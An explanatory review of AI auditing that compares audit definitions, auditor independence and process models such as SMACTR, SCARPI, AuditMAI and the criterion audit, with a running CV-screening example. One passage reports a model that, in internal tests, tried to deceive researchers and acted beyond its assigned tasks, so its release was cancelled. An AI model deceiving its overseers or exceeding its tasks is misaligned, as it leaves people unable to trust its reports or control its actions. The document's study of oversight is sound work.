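# Auditing AI systems: process models and measurable outcomes

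## What an AI audit is and what it has to produce

An AI audit systematically compares an AI system, or the practices of the people who build and run it, with stated criteria. The auditor then reports a conclusion to someone else. Regulators use audits to check whether a system meets the law, companies commission them to find faults before customers do, and researchers and journalists carry them out to expose harm. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the academic literature on AI auditing from a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues, *Auditing Algorithms*. Most of the vocabulary is older and comes from other kinds of audit.

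*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines the general parts of an audit. The criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. Evidence is verifiable information relevant to the criteria, such as records or statements of fact. A finding is the result of the comparison, and the conclusion is the auditor's overall judgement based on all the findings and the purpose of the audit. Every audit also has an object, which is the thing being examined, and the auditor has to state its boundaries. The audit also has a reader, who may be neither the client who requested it nor the organisation that was audited.

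In an invented example, a retailer uses a tool that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and its recruiters phone only those who score above 70. The object of the audit is the tool as the retailer uses it to fill warehouse jobs. One criterion is that applicants with the same qualifications should on average score within 2 points of each other, whatever their names suggest about their origin. For evidence, the auditor feeds the tool 500 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name. The average gap is 6 points, so the finding is that the tool fails this criterion. The auditor weighs this against the findings on other criteria, such as record-keeping, and concludes that the retailer should stop using the tool for warehouse jobs until the vendor has corrected it. The reader of the audit is the head of recruitment, who has to decide whether to switch the tool off.

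Lam and colleagues, in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), argue that an external audit has to end in a determination, such as a pass or a fail, so that the people who rely on it can act. Diakopoulos is more cautious, and writes in *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026) that an audit produces information that other people still have to understand and apply. He also wants the auditor to be clear about the scope, the thresholds and any weakness in the data, which a pass or fail alone doesn't convey.

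### Evaluation, assurance and certification

The word "audit" has different meanings in writing on AI, partly because it came into the field from two traditions. *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), published by the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a British government body, distinguishes business and compliance audits from bias audits. Business and compliance audits began with the checking of financial statements and later spread to tax and data protection. Bias audits come from research on discrimination, in which the investigator submits inputs and observes the outputs. Mökander gives the best-known example, a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés and found that white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than black-sounding ones. Social scientists have tended to run audits as adversaries of the institution they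 study, while professional firms aim to "produce comfort", a phrase Mökander takes from the accounting scholar Michael Power.

An evaluation is narrower than an audit. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines an audit as a formal process and an evaluation as a test within it, such as a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). In this sense, the test with 500 pairs of CVs is an evaluation, and it is part of an audit because the auditor had a criterion to judge the result against and a duty to report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement or analysis of a system or the organisation behind it, and uses "verification" for confirming whether a particular claim is true. The audits it describes include both.

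Other definitions depend on who does the audit and why. In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane and colleagues define an audit as any evaluation that is independent of the development process and serves accountability. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), Davis, Martin and Moon start from aviation, where an audit needs an independent external auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and system-level evidence for any system-level requirement. Much of what is called AI auditing would not qualify. Of the 58 documents on auditing integrated AI systems that Davis and colleagues reviewed, nearly two-thirds proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one.

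"Assurance" has the least settled meaning of these words. In British government guidance, as summarised by the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), it means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, and auditing is one of several ways to do so. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) contrast the two in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. In their scheme, an audit examines outcomes, mostly after deployment, and looks for fault, while assurance also covers the development process, continues throughout the system's life and aims to improve it. They acknowledge that others call all of this auditing, and say they chose "assurance" partly for its more constructive tone. Diakopoulos uses the word for almost the opposite case, an exercise that a product team carries out on its own product. Accountants use "reasonable" or "limited"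 assurance to mean a degree of confidence. A reader who finds the word in an audit report should check which meaning the writer intended.

A certificate is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. The certifier usually grants or withholds it on the basis of an audit. Buyers see the certifier's mark but seldom the test results. The mark of UL, an American product-testing organisation, goes onto 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. An audit need not lead to a certificate, and the audit of the CV tool would be just as useful with a bad result.

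### Who audits

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself or has someone do it on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the auditor has an interest in the organisation, most often as a customer, as when the retailer audits the vendor of its CV tool. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent body, such as a certifier or a government agency.

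Writers on AI use these labels but define them differently. If the vendor pays a consultancy to audit the CV tool, ISO's definitions make that a first-party audit when the consultancy acts on the vendor's behalf and a third-party audit when it acts as an independent certifier. Hartmann and colleagues, in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), would call it second-party, because they reserve "third-party" for auditors who have no contract with the developer. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), would call the consultancy an "external" auditor and use "third party" for people the organisation has not hired, including journalists and non-profits. Yet Raji and colleagues, in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), observe that by convention the work of journalists and academics does not count as auditing. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) extends "second-party" to a different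 team within the same company.

Mökander and colleagues, in *Auditing large language models* (2023), note that internal auditors can see how a company works but run a higher risk of colluding with it, and that managers may ignore recommendations that threaten the business. External auditors are more credible but see less of the company. An audit's label doesn't show how it handled this trade-off, so readers need to know who chose the auditor, who paid, and what the company let the auditor examine.

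Published evaluation reports have given little detail about evaluators' access and resources, or about how they were selected and paid. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 where a report left a topic out and 2 where it covered the topic fully. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how the organisation had selected and paid them. The lowest figure probably overstates the problem, because many of the 20 were developers' accounts of their own models, which rarely involve hiring an outside auditor. This does not explain the low score for access and resources.

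### What auditors examine

The CV tool may well run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, which the vendor rents from another company. Mökander and colleagues propose three kinds of audit. A governance audit examines how the company that built the language model develops and tests its systems, and who there is responsible for what. A model audit examines the language model before anyone has turned it into a product. An application audit examines the CV tool.

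None of them can replace the others. An auditor who examines only the language model won't learn about the retailer's cut-off at 70, and one who examines only the CV tool can't tell where the training data came from. Yet over 57% of the measures proposed for responsible AI applied to the model and only 3% to the full system, according to a count by Rismani and colleagues that Davis and colleagues cite.

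AI audits can also be divided into process audits, which examine how an organisation builds, tests and governs its systems, and outcome audits, which examine what a system does or causes. Governance audits are process audits, while audits of models and applications are mostly outcome audits. According to Mökander, research on both kinds is flourishing, but researchers working on one seldom take notice of the other. He argues that a workable audit needs elements of both.

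Evidence about process supports only limited conclusions about outcomes, and the reverse is also true. The vendor of the CV tool could have a careful testing procedure and still sell a biased tool, because the procedure never included names. It could also have no procedure and pass the paired-CV test by luck, then perhaps fail it after the next update. Kim and colleagues, whose framework covers both process and outcomes, take it as a widely accepted premise that good process causes good outcomes. They do not try to test this, and say that doing so properly would need long studies across many fields. The premise is plausible, but a good mark for process is still only indirect evidence about the system.

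### Auditability

An auditor can examine only what has left evidence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of an AI system and the processes around it to be assessed systematically and independently against set standards. It distinguishes auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. A company could make an opaque, confidential model auditable by keeping thorough records and giving an auditor access to them.

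The builders have to provide for this in advance, because an auditor cannot recover records that were never made. If the vendor of the CV tool updates it every month and keeps neither the old versions nor the old scores, an auditor who arrives in September cannot establish how the tool treated applicants in March. Running the March CVs through the September version would test a different tool. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) calls a claim undecidable when required evidence is missing, which means the auditor can report neither a pass nor a fail.

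The problem is worse for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out chains of actions, because an agent's own log may be the only record of what it did and who approved it. In one example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a mail gateway has logged a delivery, but the log of the firm's authorisation server contains no permission for it. An auditor who had only the agent's log could easily miss this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore asks developers to log an agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, including the plans it rejected, and asks the companies that deploy agents to protect those logs against tampering.

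### The comparison with financial auditing

People who propose AI audits usually compare them to financial audits. Transparency Coalition, an American campaign group, writes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, its account of recent state laws, that AI auditors "will act like financial accounting firms". The comparison appeals because financial auditors read confidential records and give a conclusion that outsiders rely on without seeing the records, and an AI company's trade secrets call for something similar. Brundage and colleagues match the system card, a developer's published description of a model and its risks, to the financial statement, and safety and security measures to the internal controls that an accountant tests.

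They also draw warnings from finance. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm could end up auditing work it had helped design. Financial audits also have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, although much of the public believes they guarantee there is none.

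The comparison with financial auditing fits the institutions better than the measurements. Financial accounts share a unit, money, so amounts can be added across departments and errors can be compared by size. AI auditing has no agreed unit. The CV tool's gap of 6 points, a leak of applicants' addresses and a wrongly rejected candidate cannot be added together, and Verma and colleagues list the lack of standardised metrics among the main obstacles to auditing AI. People may not even agree on how to measure a single property. Mökander and colleagues point out that some definitions of fairness exclude one another, so an auditor has to make a value judgement in choosing between them. Accountants also exercise judgement, but within a system of measurement that their readers already share.

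An AI audit's conclusions can also go out of date faster than a financial audit's. A financial audit covers a year that is already over, but an AI system can change every week, as its developer adjusts the model or the software around it and as people find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". The tests become outdated too; Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

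### Procedures without numbers, numbers without procedures

The steps of a financial audit developed alongside the measurements it relies on. For AI audits, people have mostly developed the two separately, and each has gaps that the other does not automatically fill.

A process model is an ordered set of audit stages, each with its inputs, activities and outputs. An auditor following one settles the scope, gathers documents, tests the system and then reports. The stages don't define what counts as a good result. Two auditors could take the CV tool through identical stages, find the same 6-point gap, and disagree about whether it passes because one allows a gap of 2 points and the other allows 10. ISO wants auditors who work independently to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances, but a shared list of stages will not achieve that. Kim and colleagues argue more generally that many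 existing approaches are too abstract to put into practice or lack concrete standards for judging a system.

A metric is a defined rule that turns observations into a number. "An average gap of 6 points" looks exact, but readers can't tell from it why the auditor measured scores instead of the share of applicants who got a telephone call, which names were on the CVs, or whether the invented CVs resemble those of real applicants for warehouse jobs. The head of recruitment also can't tell from the average what to do, because a gap of 6 points may change nothing for applicants who score around 40 but decide the outcome for those who score around 70.

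## Audit stages inside the organisation that builds the system

Some of the earliest process models for AI audits were meant for a company's own staff. Clark (2018), a machine learning auditor at the bank Capital One, observed in *The Machine Learning Audit* that no standard procedure existed. His proposal, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, adapted a process used by the people he audited, the Cross Industry Standard Process for Data Mining (CRISP-DM). CRISP-DM divides a data project into six steps: understanding the business, understanding the data, preparing the data, modelling, evaluation and deployment. The auditor follows the same steps and checks the work at each. During modelling, for example, the auditor checks that the developers kept some data back for testing, because a model can do very well on data it has learned from and badly on new data.

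Clark emphasised evaluation most. For a model that approves loans, the auditor invents applications covering every combination of rich and poor postcodes, income levels and the region's main ethnic groups, then looks for differences in the outcome. An auditor can do this without advanced mathematics, as long as the developers help. But Clark did not say how large a difference counts as a failure, or who should act on the report.

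### SMACTR, stage by stage

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) divides an internal audit into five stages, abbreviated as SMACTR: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. A dedicated team of employees carries out the audit while their colleagues are still building the system, and judges the system against ethical principles the company has declared. Raji and colleagues describe the work as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and think AI development needs to slow down.

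The example is an invented consultancy, Company X, which has five principles: transparency, fairness, safety, responsibility and privacy. One client, Happy-Go-Lucky, wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles. Another client wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

In scoping, the auditors start from the product team's list of requirements and the company's statement of principles. They ask what the system is for, whom it might affect and where anyone has used something similar, but they hardly examine the system itself. They write an ethical review of the intended use, to which independent specialists and members of marginalised groups should contribute, and a social impact assessment, which describes the possible harms and their severity. The worst outcome the auditors expect from the photo booth is an excluded or annoyed customer, while a mistake by the child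 abuse tool could lead to a death or break up a family.

Mapping deals with the people involved and the decisions they have already made. The auditors interview the engineers, read the records of earlier versions and secure the cooperation they will need later. They produce a map of who did what, interview transcripts, and the beginnings of a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from safety engineering in which a team lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. False alarms from the child abuse tool would overwhelm staff and might separate families that could have recovered, while a missed case might leave a child injured or dead. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. Raji and colleagues treat this trade-off as a question of values, which nobody can answer until the company has stated its values. Less obviously, the photo booth may fail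 customers with autism, or those from cultures with different ideas about smiling in a formal photograph.

In artifact collection, the auditors draw up a checklist of the documents and records that should exist, and the engineers supply them. The two most important are a model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes the data and how it was gathered. The smile detector was trained on CelebA, a public set of face photographs. The CelebA datasheet shows a fairly even split between men and women, but 77.8% of the people are 45 or younger.

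If documents are missing, the auditors may write them or require the product team to do so. Documents written afterwards are weaker evidence than records made at the time, because they depend on what people remember. A complete checklist also can't show that anyone followed the documents on it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident procedures on file but left known vulnerabilities unpatched before its 2017 data breach.

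The auditors do not test the system until the fourth stage. They try to provoke the failures listed in the FMEA, which Raji and colleagues call adversarial testing. They show the smile detector pictures designed to confuse it, and give the child abuse tool a range of user profiles to see whether it has learned to associate risk with race or poverty. This stage produces the test results and a chart that ranks the risks. In the example, the smile detector works less well for some groups that are scarce in its training data, which puts the fairness principle at risk. Both products also raise privacy concerns, because one handles faces and the other children's records.

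In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles and finish the risk analysis. They then write a remediation plan with the engineers. All the documents go into a design history file, an idea taken from the medical device industry, and the auditors condense it into a summary report. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, the photo booth example ends fairly well. The engineers retrain the model on more varied faces, leave the smile trigger off unless the customer switches it on, and explain how the booth stores photographs. Company X can then go ahead with the booth, but it may well delay or cancel the child abuse tool.

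The framework's diagram, reproduced in *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), also has a post-audit step. It consists of a decision to proceed or stop, changes to the design, and a check that the engineers have made those changes. The auditors' documents inform the decision, but the auditors cannot veto it.

### Ordinal scores from judgement

The closest thing to a metric in SMACTR is its risk-ranking chart. Auditors judge each failure's likelihood from how often it occurred in adversarial testing and its severity from the social impact assessment and interviews, then combine the two into a rating of "high", "mid" or "low".

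These scores are ordinal, so they rank risks but don't measure how much greater a "high" risk is than a "mid" one. Using adversarial tests to estimate likelihood is also a problem, because testers choose inputs that they expect to cause trouble. If the smile detector fails on 30 of 100 such pictures, it doesn't follow that 30% of customers will have a problem. The failure rate also depends on the tester, since a more inventive one would find a higher rate in the same booth.

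Liu and colleagues adapted SMACTR for medicine and rated failures with numbers instead of words. In their example audit of a system that detects hip fractures, the auditors scored severity from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death) and occurrence from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). They combined the two scores into a risk priority number. Many such analyses also score how easily staff would notice a failure before it did harm. The auditors left this score out because most of the failures would have been hard to notice, so the scores would have been nearly the same.

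Engineers usually calculate the risk priority number by multiplying the scores. On the hip fracture scales, a failure that could kill a patient but happens at most twice a year would get 4 × 1 = 4. A harmless failure that happens several times a day would get 1 × 4 = 4. A hospital should not treat these as equally serious. Liu and colleagues warn against using the number to measure safety or to set a threshold for acceptable risk. They recommend using it to decide what to deal with first, and as a baseline for the next audit.

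*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* doesn't specify a pass mark, such as how close to equal a classifier's performance must be across groups. Safety engineers usually define a level below which they tolerate a risk, and Raji and colleagues think something similar could be developed for ethics. Without one, Company X's auditors could rate the smile detector's unfairness as a "high" risk and still be unable to tell the engineers when the problem is fixed.

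### SCARPI and the older audit frameworks

In *Keeping AI in Check*, Brackmann criticises SMACTR and similar models for ignoring the procedures that large companies already have for auditing and governing their IT. He searched three literature databases, kept 57 papers and found that they mostly offered general recommendations. SCARPI, the model he built from this review, has four phases: define scope, collect and assess, reflect and plan, and implement.

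The phases draw on two older frameworks. The 2018 edition of ISO 19011, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems*, provides the sequence, from setting up an audit programme to following up on its conclusions. COBIT, a framework ISACA first issued in 1996 for governing a company's information technology, provides objectives for managers, for instance on strategy and risk. Brackmann thinks neither is enough for AI because ISO 19011 is too general, and COBIT gives little guidance on carrying out an audit and doesn't adequately cover how software is developed.

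In the first phase, the company writes down the objectives, criteria, methods, team and timetable of the audit. Journalists, researchers and users can suggest harms to look for. The second phase produces findings from interviews, fairness and performance metrics, and the views of people outside the development team. In the third, the auditors draw conclusions and write a mitigation plan. They also keep a design history file, an idea Brackmann took from SMACTR. The engineers then carry out the plan. If they discover a new problem, they record it and leave it for the next audit cycle.

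Critical failures, such as unlawful discrimination, are an exception. The company must then halt the deployment or return to an earlier version, and start a new audit at once. A designated body, such as the ethics review board or executive management, has the power to order this. SMACTR has no equivalent rule. Under SCARPI, however, the company sets the risk threshold in the third phase, after it has seen the findings. The vendor of the CV tool from the earlier example could learn that the gap was 6 points and then decide to tolerate 7. Brackmann calls choosing the threshold "a non-trivial challenge" and refers readers to guidance from the European Commission and the British data protection regulator. Setting the threshold in the first phase, together with the criteria, would be safer.

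SCARPI's users can keep a confidential internal version of a document to protect trade secrets and put an external version in a shared repository. The external counterpart of the design history file is a Public Transparency Statement, which may describe the fairness metrics in use, how they have changed over time, and any known bias that the company is still investigating. Most companies would otherwise publish less. But the company decides what counts as a trade secret, and the model includes no outside check that the two versions agree.

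Brackmann claims that SCARPI also improves on SMACTR by involving outsiders and continuing after release. The difference is smaller than he suggests, since Raji and colleagues also bring outsiders into the ethical review and recommend testing products after launch. SCARPI mainly adds the connection to ISO 19011 and COBIT and the rule for halting a deployment. Nobody has yet shown that it works in practice. Brackmann leaves evaluation to future work and suggests case studies in companies that already use COBIT.

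### What continuous auditing needs

SCARPI is continuous in that people repeat the cycle, though months may pass between rounds. "Continuous" has a stricter meaning in finance, where software collects and checks evidence automatically. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) describes the infrastructure that AI auditing would need to work this way.

An audit can start with an audit question, something specific the auditor wants to know, such as who created a model or what its developers did to reduce bias. The evidence that answers the question is called an auditable artefact. Artefacts can be static, such as a record of design decisions, or dynamic, such as the log a system produces as it runs.

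One of the two industrial cases is a government agency whose AI system extracts key facts, such as the operator's name, from environmental permits. The people who run the system want to know its average confidence for each kind of fact over time, so it has to record its confidence in every suggestion, along with the time and the software version. It also needs to log the corrections that staff make, because confidence is only the model's estimate of whether it is right, and errors could increase while the average stays steady. In the other case, a platform for sharing health data, the auditor may need to establish whether the software checked for patients' consent when it collected their data.

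AuditMAI describes the infrastructure in three views. The knowledge view is a library of audit questions, documentation standards, tools and metrics. The process view has four steps: scoping the audit, setting up the collection of artefacts, collecting them while the system runs, and analysing and reporting the results. The architecture view consists of four software services that support these steps: one helps select the questions, one prepares the collection, one stores the artefacts, and one lets auditors search them and produce reports.

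Combining the records is much of the difficulty. The components in the two cases used several programming languages and file formats, so the logs had to be converted to a common structure before an auditor could follow one case through the whole system. Logging everything would be impractical and could violate people's privacy. The choice of tools also matters, because many popular fairness tools apply a rule from American employment law, and a company elsewhere could automate the wrong test without noticing.

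Waltersdorfer and colleagues have built part of the design as a prototype, AuditBox, and plan a full evaluation. They admit that relying on their own two projects may have biased the requirements. Gomez and colleagues say that continuous auditing needs a large initial investment, continued engineering work and digital skills that internal auditors often lack. The auditing software also needs auditing, which could lead to an endless series of audits.

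Automation would still help with systems that change between audits. High-risk areas typically get an internal audit once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers of the most advanced models release a major one about every 110 days, or about three between audits. The vendor of the CV tool could rerun its paired CVs after each monthly update and have the software raise an alarm when the gap exceeded a limit, which someone would first have to set.

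### How the models compare

None of these models supplies a number that a system must reach. SCARPI requires a risk threshold but leaves its value to the company.

| Model | Stages | Main outputs | Who decides what happens | Numerical pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP-DM audit | Business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation, deployment | Audit report | Not specified | None |
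| SMACTR | Scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing, reflection, then a post-audit step | Impact assessment, FMEA, risk chart, remediation plan, design history file, summary report | Company leadership, informed by the auditors | None; risks rated high, mid or low |
| Medical algorithmic audit | As in SMACTR | Risk priority numbers, error analysis, audit summary | Developers can change the system; hospitals can limit or stop its use | None; its designers warn against one |
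| SCARPI | Define scope, collect and assess, reflect and plan, implement | Findings, mitigation plan, design history file, Public Transparency Statement | Ethics review board or executive management | The company sets a threshold after the findings |
| AuditMAI | Scoping, set-up, artefact collection, analysis and reporting | Logs, answers to audit questions, reports | Not specified | None |

Seven-stage models and models for third-party auditors divide the work differently, and maturity scales score the organisation's practices instead of the system.

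### Independence and the power to stop a release

Internal auditors share their company's interests, as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* concedes, and their audit can turn into reputation management. Gomez and colleagues note that outsiders may see a purely internal audit as "marking one's own homework".

The usual argument for internal audits is that employees can look at the training data and unfinished versions of a system and get the design changed before anyone uses it. External audits have tended to come after release, when a system may already have harmed people.

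In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks, Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The case shows that insiders can stop a release, even one planned for the following month. It is weaker evidence that internal judgement is independent, because OpenAI set the bar, tested the model and made the decision itself. It also doesn't show how many models with similar faults other companies have released.

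The reply is right that outsiders lack authority, but it overstates their lack of access. Outsiders can examine a system before release if the company lets them. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain its model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous purposes, though METR had no access to the model itself. But METR could only make recommendations. Unless a regulator intervenes, only the company can decide to stop a release. An internal auditor may not have that power either. Under SCARPI, it can rest with executive management, who may be the people most eager to launch.

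Gomez and colleagues propose that internal auditors report directly to the board, and that staff who helped design a safety measure wait some time before auditing it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires its signatories to assign responsibility for checking how they manage systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive on the company's staff who brings in outside specialists. Employees can handle the most sensitive material, while the specialists add expertise and credibility. A fully outsourced team might look more independent, but the company would have to share more secrets with it.

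Reporting to the board should protect internal auditors from pressure by a product manager with a deadline, but less so if the board also wants the product released. The board may then overrule the auditors, but their test results and design history file remain, and an external auditor with access to these records can establish what the company knew when it released the product.

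## Audit stages for outside auditors

Unlike employees who audit their own company's AI system, outside auditors may not know that a system exists or be able to ask a colleague for its records. Process models for outside auditors therefore have to address problems that hardly arise inside a company, such as choosing a target, getting evidence and checking that the company's documents are true.

### Seven stages and 435 tools

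Ojewale and colleagues, in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), collected 435 tools that people can use to audit AI and interviewed 35 practitioners. The tools included checklists and guidebooks as well as software. They sorted the tools by purpose into seven audit stages.

| Stage | What the auditor does | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Finds systems that need examining and the harm they may do | 45 |
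| Standards identification and management | Settles the principles and rules for judging the system | 194 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Gets evidence through access that the company provides | 13 |
| Data collection | Gathers evidence without relying on the company | 43 |
| Performance analysis | Measures and explains how the system behaves | 126 |
| Audit communication | Presents the results to a wider audience | 2 |
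| Advocacy | Campaigns for a remedy | 14 |

The numbers add up to slightly more than 435 because a tool can serve more than one stage.

Suppose a journalist hears from several applicants with foreign names that the retailer with the CV tool never phones them. She uses discrimination law as her standard. The vendor refuses her access, so she applies for warehouse jobs with pairs of invented CVs. She can't see the tool's scores, so she counts phone calls instead. She publishes the results, and a campaign group uses them to demand that the retailer drop the tool. Her audit skips the transparency infrastructure stage. *AI auditing*, which Ojewale co-wrote, reduces the seven stages to four and notes that some audits skip stages.

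Ojewale and colleagues used the seven stages to classify tools and did not test the stages as an audit procedure. They did not ask the practitioners about the stages, but matched the interview answers to them afterwards. They searched mainly in English and found mostly Western tools.

Some stages have very few tools. The two tools for communication both display datasets as charts, and Ojewale and colleagues found no registry where auditors could publish their reports. They also found no tools designed for cleaning and organising audit data, although one government auditor said that working out what a database's tables and columns meant was 90% of the work.

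The counts are only a rough guide to what auditors need. Standards identification has the most tools, but many of them are statements of principle, which are much easier to produce than software. Practitioners still complained that the available standards were too vague or covered only fairness, and one asked, "What are we auditing for?" Performance analysis has 126 tools, but hardly any support qualitative work. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop talk about the same interviews and tools, adds that evaluation methods often work in only one language and ignore the setting in which people use a system.

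Practitioners complained most often about access to data. Companies built most of the tools in the transparency infrastructure stage, and several interviewees distrusted them. Before an auditor can query a platform through its API, the company often asks what she intends to study, which gives it a chance to prepare. One journalist preferred to study a system's outputs from the outside, because "the outputs are the real-life impact".

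Collecting data independently gives auditors more freedom but takes more effort. Many write scrapers, which copy data from websites and keep breaking. Companies may also retaliate. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers studying its advertising with Ad Observer, a tool that let users donate data. Facebook first suggested that a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission required this, but withdrew the claim when the agency called it inaccurate.

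Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, compares the seven stages with a general account of accountability, in which a forum questions someone, discusses the answers, reaches a judgement and can impose a sanction. The seven stages do not explicitly include a debate with the company or an update to the AI system. Leaving out the debate could lead to mistakes. For example, if the journalist always sent the CV with the foreign name second, the retailer might be able to show that it had filled the job by then.

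### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues designed the criterion audit for companies that have to show they comply with a law or standard. The auditor divides the legal duty into criteria, conditions that evidence can clearly show to be met or unmet. A system complies only if it meets all of them. Lam and colleagues work for BABL AI, which sells these audits. Their main example is a set of criteria for New York City's law on automated hiring tools.

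The law requires at least an analysis of disparate impact, which here means differences in how often a tool favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Lam and colleagues turned this into eight criteria. For example, the company has to define the tool, the dataset, the groups, the favourable outcome and the metric, and disclose how the groups compare. They added three criteria on governance and three on risk assessment, which the law does not explicitly require, because they think a calculation alone cannot show how a tool affects people. A company could therefore do everything the law explicitly requires and still fail their audit.

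Sub-criteria specify what evidence the auditor should look for. The vendor of the CV tool would have to say whether the favourable outcome is a score above 70, an interview or a job, and one sub-criterion requires it to justify the choice. An auditor who knows data science then judges whether the justification is good enough. The choice matters because the same tool could look fair when the vendor counts interviews and unfair when it counts jobs.

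For governance, the vendor needs a person or committee accountable for disparate impact, with clearly defined duties. A sub-criterion requires that person or committee to have real influence over changes to the product. The evidence might be a risk committee's charter and its members' testimony. The vendor must also prove that the person or committee has carried out those duties. This proof would guard against unused procedures like those at Equifax.

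An auditor can test the system herself, which Lam and colleagues call direct assessment, or examine tests the company has already done, which they call indirect verification. They wrote the New York criteria for indirect verification. Indirect verification is cheaper when a company has many systems and its own internal auditors, but it also makes it easier for an auditor to approve the company's work without properly examining it.

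The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor learns about the system through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The company submits documents for each criterion. The auditor may ask for more, and forms a preliminary opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for instance by watching an engineer repeat a calculation or by reading the company's communication logs, and reaches a final opinion.
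4. The auditor publishes a report that shows whether the company met each criterion, the overall outcome and the formal opinion.
5. The system receives a certification that states the outcome.

The opinion follows the practice of financial auditing. An accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to matter to the people who rely on them. She does not promise that every figure is right, but she has to judge whether she has enough suitable evidence for her opinion. Lam and colleagues want AI auditors to make the same kinds of judgement, using statistical tests where these help. They concede that there is little training for this and that most AI auditors learn on the job.

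Financial auditors can choose among four defined types of opinion, including a "disclaimer", in which they explain why they are giving no opinion. AI auditing has no widely accepted equivalent. The closest is in the audit rules under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Those rules provide for opinions that are "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

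The criteria are better at showing whether a company has examined its tool properly than whether the tool is fair. None of the 14 sets a maximum acceptable difference between groups. The vendor of the CV tool would have a good chance of passing if it measured its 6-point gap correctly, disclosed it and assessed the risk. Lam and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that an audit can be only as demanding as the law or standard behind it.

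### A checklist for European inspectors

Galdon Clavell, in *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2023), describes an end-to-end, socio-technical audit. The auditor follows a system from data collection to its effects on people, and examines the people and institutions around it as well as the software. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the European Union's data protection authorities, commissioned the checklist but has not adopted it as its official position.

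The audit starts with a model card that is broader than the one in SMACTR because it also covers who is responsible for the system, what part humans play in its decisions and how someone can challenge the result. The auditor notes which supporting documents exist, such as a data protection risk assessment, and the company has to justify any gaps.

The auditor then draws a system map, which the developers correct and complete. The map distinguishes the model, the system and the process. In the CV example, the model calculates the score, the system includes the software that reads the CVs and displays the ranking, and the process continues until a recruiter phones a candidate. The cut-off at 70 would therefore appear on the map even though it is not part of the model.

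For inspections by data protection authorities, Galdon Clavell adds well over 100 questions, many of them linked to articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Most are about whether something exists or has been done. One covers whether the company has set a threshold for when a result is too far from what it expected, but not what that threshold should be, so a company could truthfully answer "yes" even if its threshold were too high for any result to exceed.

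The third step is to look for what Galdon Clavell calls moments and sources of bias. The eight moments are the points at which information changes form: from the world into data, then to a population, a sample, a set of variables, patterns, predictions and decisions, and back into the world. The sources are the causes of bias, such as an unrepresentative sample.

For the CV tool, the hiring records that the vendor used as data may reflect the preferences of earlier recruiters, and the sample may contain too few warehouse applicants. When predictions become decisions, recruiters may trust the score too much, which is known as automation bias. The decisions also affect the world, because rejected applicants don't get the experience that would improve their next CV. A test with paired CVs can reveal a gap, but the auditor needs something like this list to find its cause.

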